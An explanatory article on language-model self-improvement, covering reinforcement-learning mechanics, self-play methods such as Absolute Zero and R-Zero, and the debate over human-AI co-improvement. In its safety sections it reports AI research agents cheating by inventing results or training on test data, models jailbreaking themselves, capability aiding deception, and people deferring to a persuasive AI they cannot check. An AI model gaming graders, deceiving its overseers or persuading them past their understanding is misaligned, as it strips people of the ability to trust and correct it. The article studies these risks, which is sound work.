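# Self-improvement and co-improvement of language models: self-play, self-set tasks and joint research with people

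## What does it mean for a language model to improve itself?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. A model improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself. Some measure has to define "better". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes this dependence on a measure in its definition and traces the failures of self-improvement loops back to it.

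Developers first train a language model to continue text, using very large collections of it, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may continue with another question instead of answering. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and counted how often each tried to answer. Given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried least often. The Qwen2.5 models, from Alibaba, tried every time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the first stage of their training already included question-and-answer text. So an experiment that starts from a base model may be starting from one that has already been trained on examples of answering questions.

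### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks and receives a number, called the reward, for each complete attempt, or rollout. A verifier checks whether the rollout is correct. In mathematics, the verifier is often a program that compares the final answer with a stored one (the gold answer), and in programming it is often a set of tests that the code has to pass. The reward is usually 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. A task's pass rate is the share of its rollouts that the verifier accepts.

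Verifiers of this kind are simple, and developers adapt the tasks to them. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training set designed so that every answer would be a whole number, because a program can compare whole numbers reliably. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses such rewards to update the weights by comparing rollouts on the same task. If four of eight rollouts on a problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other four receive 0, the mean reward is 0.5. In the simplest version, each rollout's advantage is its reward minus that mean, so correct rollouts get +0.5 and incorrect ones get −0.5. For every token in every rollout, the training program computes the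 small weight change that would make that token more likely and multiplies it by the rollout's advantage. The sum of these changes makes the correct rollouts somewhat more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, without anyone supplying a worked solution.

If all eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 1, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight are incorrect, because the mean is then 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases, the model learns nothing from the problem despite generating eight full attempts.

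Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what happens between these extremes. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update points from the average incorrect rollout towards the average correct one, and its strength is k(G − k)/G². The original GRPO has one more step: it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. That turns +0.5 and −0.5 into +1 and −1, and the strength becomes √(k(G − k))/G. Liu and colleagues dropped the division and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". For groups of eight, the formulas give:

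| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Strength without division | Strength with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With or without the division, an even split between successes and failures moves the weights most, other things being equal. The division narrows the gap between evenly split and lopsided problems without reversing their order. Practitioners disagree a little about how to read this. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) says the division makes the formula respond most strongly to problems where nearly all rollouts have the same outcome. That is true of the odd rollout out: a single failure among seven successes gets an advantage of about −2.65 instead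 of −0.875.

Groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail are common. If a problem's pass rate is p, the probability of this for G rollouts is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% at a pass rate of 50% and about 66% at a pass rate of 95%. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates.

This waste grows as the model improves. *DAPO* found that the proportion of problems on which every rollout was correct rose during training. It therefore sampled more problems than each training step needed and discarded those on which the rollouts were all correct or all incorrect. Added to *DAPO*'s other changes, this filtering raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 42% to 50%. Filtering cannot help with problems the model never solves. Liu and colleagues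 point out that if a model never produces a correct rollout, reinforcement learning has no signal with which to improve it.

A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. More of the problems become too easy, the rest may still be too hard, and somebody has to supply new ones in between. People can write them, but this is slow and expensive. A model that sets its own tasks is appealing in practice because it can, in principle, keep producing problems of the right difficulty as it improves.

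### Where the idea came from

Self-improvement came from games. In self-play, a program makes its own tasks or opponents and learns from the contest. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) lists earlier successes in checkers (1959), backgammon (1995) and Go (2016), and applies self-play to simulated worlds in which nobody wins. One version of an agent, "Alice", performs some actions and stops. A second version, "Bob", must then undo or repeat them. Bob's reward falls with the time Bob takes. Alice's reward is Bob's time minus Alice's own, and never less than zero. If Alice needs 5 steps and Bob 12, Alice earns 7 (before scaling). Once Bob also needs only 5, Alice earns nothing and has to find another task. Alice does best with the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet complete, which produces a curriculum, an order of tasks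 from easy to hard, without a human planner. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to language models by having GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write instructions for its own training. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) let a model grade its own answers as well.

Alice plays the role that later papers call the challenger, which makes tasks, and Bob plays the solver, which attempts them. Alice sets a task by acting in a simulated world where her actions can be reversed or repeated, so the task is possible, and the state of that world determines whether Bob has finished. A language model that writes tasks as text has neither guarantee, because it can write a question that has no answer or store a wrong answer to one that does.

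### What a system can change about itself

Researchers use "self-improvement" to describe very different kinds of work. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a position paper from Meta, sorts this work by the parts of the system that learning can change: the weights, the training data, the objective (the measure that training tries to raise), the architecture (the layout of the network) and the overall code. The paper argues for joint research by people and AI systems instead of self-improvement.

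AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms and programs. The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help.

| Kind of self-improvement | Weights | Training data | Objective | Architecture | Code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic training | yes | no | no | no | no | Training a base model to continue text |
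| Self-training on own output | yes | yes | no | no | no | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
| Self-challenging, self-play and synthetic data | yes | yes | no | no | no | Self-Instruct |
| Self-evaluation | yes | yes | yes | no | no | Self-Rewarding Language Models |
| Changing one's own algorithm or architecture | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | AlphaEvolve |
| Recursive self-improvement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Gödel machine |
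| Metaphorical use | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | Media and industry narratives |

The top row is too broad to be useful, because if ordinary training counts, every neural network improves itself. Chen and colleagues' requirement that the system take part in producing the better version is more useful, since it is met only when the model supplies some of its own training material. The table also gives self-training and self-challenging identical marks, despite an important difference. In self-training, the model writes the attempts but people may still write the questions, whereas in self-challenging the model writes both. SPICE, which draws questions from documents, and Self-Challenging Agents, which write tasks with tools, belong in the self-challenging row.

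Self-Instruct shows that a model can improve substantially by training on tasks it wrote itself, though those tasks can be poor. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks by hand. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two from earlier rounds, and asked for more. They kept a new instruction only if its wording differed enough from those already in the pool. This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, on which they trained GPT-3. On a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar language tasks, which measures the overlap between a response and a reference answer, GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8.

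One of the team then checked 200 of the examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct in only 58%, and the whole example was sound in 54%. The data still helped a lot because, before this training, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop in the right place, so it could learn even from a wrong answer in the right form. A loop meant to improve reasoning can tolerate far fewer such errors, because a wrong gold answer rewards wrong rollouts.

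In Self-Rewarding Language Models, Yuan and colleagues had a model supply its own training objective by scoring its own answers. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written answers and examples of grading. A version of the model trained only on the answers had produced the grades, and the team kept only those that ranked answers as human raters had. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored each out of five, and was trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. The next version repeated the process, using its own judgment, which the training had partly changed. Over three iterations, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its rankings of answers also came to agree more with human rankings. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and the team concluded that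 the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

There is less evidence for the entries further down the table. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one heavily used calculation in the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a real case of an AI system speeding up the production of AI systems, but the saving is small, and Weston and Foerster still class full recursive self-improvement as a theoretical vision.

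### Who sets the measure, and who checks the result

That table shows which parts of a system change. Chen and colleagues instead distinguish systems mainly by their measure of success. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external measure, such as a test suite or a proof checker. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and no external measure stays fixed. Bounded loops stabilize and outsiders can evaluate them, while open-ended ones can in principle drift in any direction.

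The two classifications sort systems differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent in Chen and colleagues' survey, is bounded on this definition because it tests each rewrite of its code on coding benchmarks that it does not alter, even though rewriting its own code seems to put it at the far end of the scale. A self-rewarding model rewrites no code, but its judge changes with every iteration, so the measure that drives its training is no longer fixed. It is not fully open-ended either, because Yuan and colleagues wrote the grading criteria and tested the result with an outside referee. I would say that whether the measure is fixed is the better guide to risk, except that a fixed measure can itself be a bad one. Chen and colleagues concede that their scheme takes the objective as given and does not cover whether it is still the right one.

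The other distinction concerns people. Chen and colleagues separate three degrees of human involvement by asking who validates an improvement:

- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews each change, as a programmer does with code that an AI assistant proposes.
- **Human on the loop:** a program, a proof checker or a trained judge produces the signal automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.
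- **Closed loop:** the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded refinement with people on the loop. Closed loops are rare in every category, and Chen and colleagues see the highest safety stakes in those that also rewrite their own definition of "better". The sample is weighted towards recent work, with 74% of the papers from 2026, and a single annotator checked the classification. It also covers only what laboratories choose to publish, so it may well miss the most advanced practice. In an essay cited by Chen and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Choosing which research problems to pursue remained the bottleneck.

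## What is co-improvement, and how strong is the case for it?

Co-improvement is research that people and AI systems do together so that each improves the other's abilities. Weston and Foerster, of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, proposed it in December 2025 as a better goal than self-improvement. Here they use "self-improvement" more narrowly than in their table of its varieties, to mean that people build a system that then improves itself without human involvement. Under co-improvement, people build the first system, then work with it to develop its successors and become more capable themselves.

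Co-improvement is therefore an alternative to the closed loop in Chen and colleagues' scheme, but the two goals aren't sharply distinct. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) asks whether recursive self-improvement includes a process that goes much faster because AI does some of the steps, while people do the rest. If it does, he notes, recursive self-improvement seems to have begun already. The main difference is that a laboratory pursuing self-improvement aims to need its researchers less, while one pursuing co-improvement aims to train AI systems to be good research partners.

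### What Weston and Foerster want developers to build

The proposal covers the whole of AI research, including the parts that come before and after the experiments:

| Activity | What people and AI systems would do together |
|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Define goals, find current failures, propose unexplored directions |
| Building benchmarks | Decide what a test should measure, construct it, refine it |
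| Inventing methods | Brainstorm architectures, algorithms, training data and code |
| Designing experiments | Plan the protocol and the ablations (runs that leave out one component to see what it contributed) |
| Running experiments | Write and carry out multi-step workflows |
| Analysing errors | Study successes and failures and feed the results into the next round |
| Safety and alignment | Develop and test methods, values and constitutions (written principles for a model's behaviour) |
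| Infrastructure | Design pipelines and make results easier to reproduce |
| Real-world use | Turn research into products and find new problems there |
| Writing up | Draft text and figures and check that they are correct |
| Group research | Combine many people's views, structure debate, look for consensus |

Researchers already use AI for code and prose, and Weston and Foerster acknowledge that co-improvement is happening to some degree. But they regard the research skills of current models as a by-product of general training. They want developers to treat collaboration like any other skill, by building benchmarks that measure it and then creating training data and methods that raise the scores. Success would mean better research. They contrast this approach with "AI scientist" systems, which automate the process from idea to finished paper and so produce papers faster.

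Proponents of co-improvement call the intended result co-superintelligence, in which AI helps people reach abilities and knowledge beyond their present ones. They would start with AI research, because progress there yields better AI collaborators, and then turn to other sciences and social problems. They also want researchers to publish their results so that others can check and build on them, with limits where openness would cause harm.

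The proposed benchmarks would measure the AI's skill as a collaborator. The proposal defines co-improvement as requiring people to improve as well but includes no comparable measure for them, so a laboratory could raise every score without its researchers learning anything.

### The argument

Weston and Foerster report no experiment, so their case rests on reasoning. It has four premises:

1. AI systems get better at the skills that developers target. Coding improved because laboratories put great effort into it, and research collaboration would improve in the same way.
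2. People and AI systems are good at different things at present, so a team can do more than either alone.
3. Major advances in AI joined new training data to new methods, as when researchers trained the AlexNet neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each took much effort and many dead ends, so anything that makes people better at research should bring the next one sooner.
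4. People who take part in every step can steer the work towards outcomes that are good for people.

They conclude that co-improvement would lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) both faster and more safely than autonomous self-improvement would.

### Is it faster?

Weston's own group now has some evidence for the premise about targeted skills. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems that came with tests into conversations. An AI system played a user who revealed the requirements gradually, changed them or reported bugs, and the final program still had to pass the original tests. The simulated users' habits came from logs of real people working with coding agents.

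After training on these conversations, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 50.6% of competition problems in conversation, up from 37.2%. Training on the same source problems in their ordinary, single-message form raised its score only to 38.0%. Neither kind of training much changed its score on problems given in a single message, which stayed at about 61%. So working with a user was a separate skill, and this model didn't learn it from ordinary training. A smaller model did learn much of it that way, as its score in conversation rose from 23.0% to 36.7% with ordinary training, compared with 43.2% after training on the conversations.

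This is still some distance from a research partner. The simulated user can see the correct solution from the start, which nobody can do in research. The training also didn't clearly save the user any work. On a benchmark rebuilt from real coding sessions, the larger model solved more tasks (38.5%, up from 34.9%), but the simulated user's correction effort, an index of how often it had to correct or nudge the model, rose from 2.91 to 3.44.

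Even with better evidence, this premise would only be a reason not to neglect collaboration. Weston and Foerster want the stronger conclusion that collaboration is preferable to autonomy, but developers can target autonomous research too, and by the same reasoning they should expect it to improve.

Most of the speed claim depends on the second premise, that people contribute something AI lacks. Li and colleagues tested this for one activity in the table, building benchmarks. They asked an AI agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, to write ten research tasks that AI systems would find hard and revise them over ten rounds. An AI judge rejected versions that were broken, impossible or pointless. Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which it scored 90 out of 100, which made the test nearly useless. In another run, a person told it in one sentence to test whether an AI system can judge if a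 scientific paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The agent scored 84.4 on that benchmark, and 43.5 when the person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the process, scored 98.0, 83.1 and 65.9 on the same three benchmarks.

The comparison is rough because there was only one run without human direction, and the agent chose its own subject in that run. The detailed specification also came with hand-picked sources, so better material may explain part of the gain. A cleaner test started from a run that had stalled after five rounds. Li and colleagues split it into two branches and gave one of them three pieces of human advice on constructing the tasks. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the benchmark from the advised branch and 88.1 on the benchmark from the other. This was a single split, but both branches had the same subject,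 sources and agent. People could evidently still contribute in October 2026 if they were specific.

Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". The speed claim can therefore hold only for a limited time, which may be short. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, eight for experiments and two for human judgment. If AI does the experiments ten times as fast, the round takes 2.8 days. An AI system working alone would finish in 0.8 days, ignoring the time it needs for its own judgments. The team is then faster overall only if it achieves more than 3.5 times as much per round as the AI does alone. If AI does the experiments a hundred times as fast, that threshold rises to 26 times.

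These numbers are invented, but in general, the faster the AI does its share of the work, the more valuable each human decision has to be. People can reduce this pressure by making fewer, larger decisions, such as what to study, and letting the AI run many experiments in between. This is a reasonable way to work, but it moves away from sharing every activity in the table.

The third premise adds little. AlexNet and its successors show that research matters and is laborious, but not that joint research beats autonomous research, because no AI system at the time could have done the work alone. The labour involved could even support the opposite conclusion. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) starts from the observation that conventional research needs more and more human effort as the problems get harder. On that view, people are the scarce input, so a process that needs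 fewer of them is attractive.

### Is it safer?

Weston and Foerster claim that joint research is more transparent and easier to steer than a self-improvement loop without people. This comparison is hard to deny, because a person who sees each step has more chances to object than one who sees only the finished system. How useful those chances are depends on whether the person understands what is happening.

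Conitzer doubts that they always will. He imagines AI doing all the work while people approve each step. Eventually they can no longer follow the work, but they let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, researchers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman system's argument about an even more capable one.

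Records of AI research are already too long for people to read many of them in full. Li and colleagues assembled 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research in which the agent cheated, for example by inventing results or training on the test data. In 128 of them, an AI model had inserted the cheating afterwards, so its exact location was known. The median record ran to over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. Of the AI monitors they tried, Claude Opus 5 did best. It found on average 73% of the cheating commands in a record, but about 30% of the commands it flagged were not cheating. Weston and Foerster hope that AI collaborators will help to find flaws in their own designs. These results suggest that they can already help, but not well enough for people to rely on them.

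The argument for joint work is better when applied to safety research. Some researchers want to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Conitzer calls fully automating it close to a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right. Keeping people in the research delays the point at which everything depends on one handover. But he adds that very fast self-improvement might leave people behind even if the AI tried to keep them involved.

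Weston and Foerster expect that co-improvement, if it succeeds, will also end in a handover to a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They argue that people will by then have had more opportunities to guide the process and will know more. This is an advantage only if the extra time produces methods that still work on the final system.

Weston and Foerster's long-term vision is also hard to reconcile with their forecast. They want people always to be a necessary part of decisions, yet they expect AI to surpass people "in all task metrics, and by a large margin". People would then no longer be needed for the work itself, and would be necessary only because laws or institutions required it. One could defend such a requirement on political or ethical grounds, but not by claiming that people make research faster. Keeping people involved also doesn't protect against misuse, which Weston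 and Foerster name as one of the dangers of self-improving AI. A system that excels at helping its users would also help those with bad intentions.

### Would more capable models be safer models?

Part of the safety case for co-improvement is that many present harms come from models that are not capable enough. Weston and Foerster give the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. They write that jailbreaks work because the model doesn't "understand" that someone is jailbreaking it. If so, better models, developed jointly, would be safer.

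This may explain some jailbreaks, but a model that recognises a trick must also refuse to go along with it, and that depends on what its training rewarded. Conitzer mentions a recent tendency of reasoning models to jailbreak themselves, a safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. Greater ability can both help and harm safety. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, can make a model better at understanding what people intend and also better at deceiving them. The cheating agents are a simpler example, since an agent has to understand a grading program quite well to exploit it.

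Weston and Foerster grant that the potential for harm can grow with capability, and say capability will reduce harm only "if done correctly". With that condition, the claim is sensible but weak. It means that some safety problems need more capable models, which is no reason to think more capable models will be safer overall.

### Three neighbouring ideas

Co-improvement contrasts most sharply with the "era of experience", a phrase from a 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. As Weston and Foerster present it, AI systems would learn mainly from their own experience and would design and run experiments by themselves in fields such as medicine and materials science. Silver and Sutton concede that this "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene" and therefore demands a great deal of trust.

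Silver and Sutton expect new knowledge to come from the results of an agent's actions in the world, while Weston and Foerster expect it to come from the exchange between agent and researcher. A laboratory could use both, with an agent that learns from its own experiments while people decide which experiments are worth running. The two positions conflict mainly over who makes that decision.

Scalable oversight has a narrower purpose, which is to find ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Zeng and colleagues describe several methods. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Other methods split a hard task into parts that people can assess, or replace most human feedback with AI feedback. A related line of work, weak-to-strong generalization, uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

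Weston and Foerster treat oversight as a problem that people and AI should work on together, and stress that each would help the other. But their fourth premise already requires a solution to that problem, because a researcher who cannot tell a sound proposal from a persuasive one has no real control over the direction of the work, even when working closely with the AI. Co-improvement might produce better methods of oversight, but until then it depends on existing ones.

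Zeng and colleagues argue that existing methods impose human values on AI from one side, and that this will not work for a superintelligence with some autonomy. They propose "super co-alignment", in which people and AI shape shared values together and human values change as well. People would still make the final decisions, automated tools would check for conflicts of values, and the AI would develop self-awareness and empathy that made it care about human welfare unprompted.

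Co-improvement is mainly about abilities and co-alignment is mainly about values, but they overlap because Weston and Foerster also want people and AI to develop values and constitutions together. Developing values jointly is the riskier part of both proposals. If a highly persuasive system helps revise the values by which people judge it, they lose the fixed standard they need to judge whether the revision was an improvement. Requiring people to make the final decision does not solve this problem, because the system may already have influenced what they want.

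### Will anyone choose it?

If people do slow the work down at some point, a laboratory that keeps them involved will fall behind one that doesn't. Conitzer reports that participants at a meeting on AI safety in October 2026 discussed recursive self-improvement as a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. Some participants rejected the comparison.

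Weston and Foerster's implicit answer is that a laboratory that cares only about winning will choose co-improvement anyway if it is faster. That works for as long as people speed up the research. Once they no longer do, competition favors research without them, and Weston and Foerster respond only by appealing to AI researchers to embrace their vision.

In *Import AI 437*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He thought the paper's researchers saw automated AI research coming and were describing how much better things would be if people could take part. He wondered whether they were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". His doubt is a forecast about how soon AI will do the research alone, which he qualifies with "perhaps".

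In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a major machine-learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) makes the opposite forecast. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone, and thinks that people can win it. He argues that in most tasks, learning and tools limit human performance far more than biology does, and that better AI makes people more capable because AI is a tool. He also ends with a vision of "co-superintelligence", but doesn't mention Weston and Foerster.

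Narayanan supports two of Weston and Foerster's premises. His team measured models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability (for instance, whether an agent succeeds consistently) rose by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks developers should train agents that work alone differently from agents that help people with creative work, because agents that work alone need that consistency and the others may be better without it. He also expects that judging AI systems, including deciding what they should be good at, will be hard to automate for a long time, which would keep people useful in research.

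Although they use the same word, Weston and Foerster disagree sharply with Narayanan about whether people will keep up with AI. Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people at everything, in which case a person's help would eventually add nothing and people working with AI would lose the race Narayanan describes. Narayanan expects people with AI to stay ahead for the foreseeable future, and wants policy to stop companies from handing control to AI systems, however capable they become. He also worries more about how collaboration affects people. He warns that relying on AI for tasks one has not yet mastered erodes whatever skill one had, and he spends about ten hours a week on learning to avoid this. If he is right, collaboration can make people less able unless they work to prevent it.

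Weston and Foerster have worked on both self-improvement and co-improvement. Weston co-wrote SPICE and Self-Challenging Agents, in which a model writes training tasks in place of people, and the position paper lists both under self-improvement. Foerster co-wrote *The AI Scientist* (2024), which presents one of the fully automated research systems that the proposal opposes.

A loop without people can still train a model to work with people. Li and colleagues' simulated conversations came from such a loop. An AI controller wrote them, kept those that the model in training solved at most 40% of the time and a stronger model at least 70%, and revised the rest. The loop did depend on outside tests, which came with the original programming problems. When an AI judge replaced those tests in selecting conversations, the smaller model averaged 25.0 over three benchmarks after training, compared with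 34.0 when the tests were used and 21.0 before training.

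## Can a model train on tasks it invents without outside data?

Li and colleagues' loop started from problems that people had written, but two methods from 2025 don't need them. In Absolute Zero, a language model writes small programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter runs the code to compute the answers. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions, a second copy answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Both methods raised scores on tests that people had written, but the answers that R-Zero counted as correct became less accurate with every round of training.

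### Absolute Zero: puzzles with computed answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, build each puzzle from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list. For the input [3, 9, 4], the output is 4. Hiding a different part each time gives three types of puzzle:

| Type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How the interpreter checks it |
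|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 9, 4] | The output | Compares it with the computed output, 4 |
| Abduction | The program and 4 | An input | Runs the program on it, so [4, 10] is also correct |
| Induction | Some input-output pairs and a short description | The program | Runs it on all the pairs, including hidden ones |

A single model is both challenger and solver. Training repeats four steps:

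1. The model sees six of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. The interpreter runs the program. The puzzle fails if the program crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model attempts the puzzle eight times, which gives an estimate of the pass rate and sets the challenger's reward.
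4. The model solves puzzles for its own reward, and one update to the weights trains both roles.

The first puzzle comes from a program that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without that program.

The challenger's reward is one minus the pass rate over eight attempts, except that it is zero if all eight fail. The reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. Without the exception, an impossible puzzle would get the full reward of 1. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

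The interpreter has already computed an answer to every deduction or abduction puzzle, so even one with a pass rate of zero is solvable. Induction is the weak point because nothing checks the description, which can be misleading even when the input-output pairs are correct.

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
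|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The mathematics scores rose most, although the models had practised only on programs. The 7B Coder model scored 50.4 overall. The previous best for comparable models of that size was 48.6, achieved by training on 57,000 problems that people had selected.

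That comparison makes Absolute Zero look better than it should, because the two models had different starting points. The model that scored 48.6 was trained from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same start. On Llama, too, training on human-selected problems did slightly better, scoring 20.5 against 19.2. But other comparisons from the same starting model favour Absolute Zero. Its 46.8 was just ahead of the 46.3 that another team reached by training the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on 8,500 selected mathematics problems. From the 7B Coder model, Absolute Zero scored 50.4, far ahead of the 44.3 reached by training on 22,000 selected coding problems. So neither self-made puzzles nor human-selected problems were consistently better.

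### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

An interpreter can only check what a program can compute. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a method for subjects that lack such a checker, and tried it on mathematics. They made a challenger and a solver from the same base model and trained them in turn:

1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each one ten times. The challenger earns most when half of the answers match the most common one.
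2. After five training steps, the challenger writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each ten times. A question stays only if between three and seven answers match the most common one, which becomes the gold answer.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps with GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the gold answer and 0 for any other.
4. The next iteration starts with the updated challenger and solver.

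If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|. The two methods therefore favour different questions:

| Pass rate (Absolute Zero) or agreement (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward for a question is highest when the solver's answers to it are evenly split, which is also when GRPO changes the weights most. To discourage repetition, R-Zero penalizes questions with similar wording. If they make up a fifth of a batch, each question's reward drops by 0.2. Without this penalty, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 45.8 instead of 49.1.

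That model had started at 42.6. Training it only on human-labelled problems raised its score to 49.0, so R-Zero did about as well without human labels. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems gave 51.3. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 48.6 to 53.7, while two OctoThinker models, which descend from Llama, gained only two or three points.

Scores on general reasoning tests also rose, though it is unclear by how much. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 7.5 points for the 4B model in their summary, but their table of results shows 4.8 (from 26.3 to 31.2).

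R-Zero also reports higher mathematics scores than Absolute Zero on all four models tested. This comparison favored R-Zero because its challenger wrote mathematics questions, while Absolute Zero's wrote programs. On general reasoning, the two scored nearly the same with the 8B Qwen model (34.5 and 34.4), and Absolute Zero scored much higher with the smaller OctoThinker model.

### How much does training the challenger add?

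Absolute Zero and R-Zero each tested a version in which the challenger wrote tasks but was not trained to write better ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero gained 5.6 points this way, compared with 7.0 when the challenger was trained. R-Zero gained 3.5 points instead of 5.1 on the 8B Qwen model, but only 2.4 instead of 7.4 on the 4B model.

Training the challenger helps, but in two of these three cases most of the improvement came from practising on tasks the model wrote without that training. Variety in the tasks seems to matter at least as much as training the challenger. When Zhao and colleagues stopped showing the challenger its earlier puzzles, the overall score fell by 3.0 points, about twice the loss from leaving the challenger untrained.

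### What happens when the majority is wrong

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's gold answers with stronger models. In one check, they took 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. In another, a Gemini model labelled the answers. The mathematics scores in the table are those of the 4B model:

| Iteration | Mathematics score | Gold answers correct, by GPT-4o | Gold answers correct, by Gemini |
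|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

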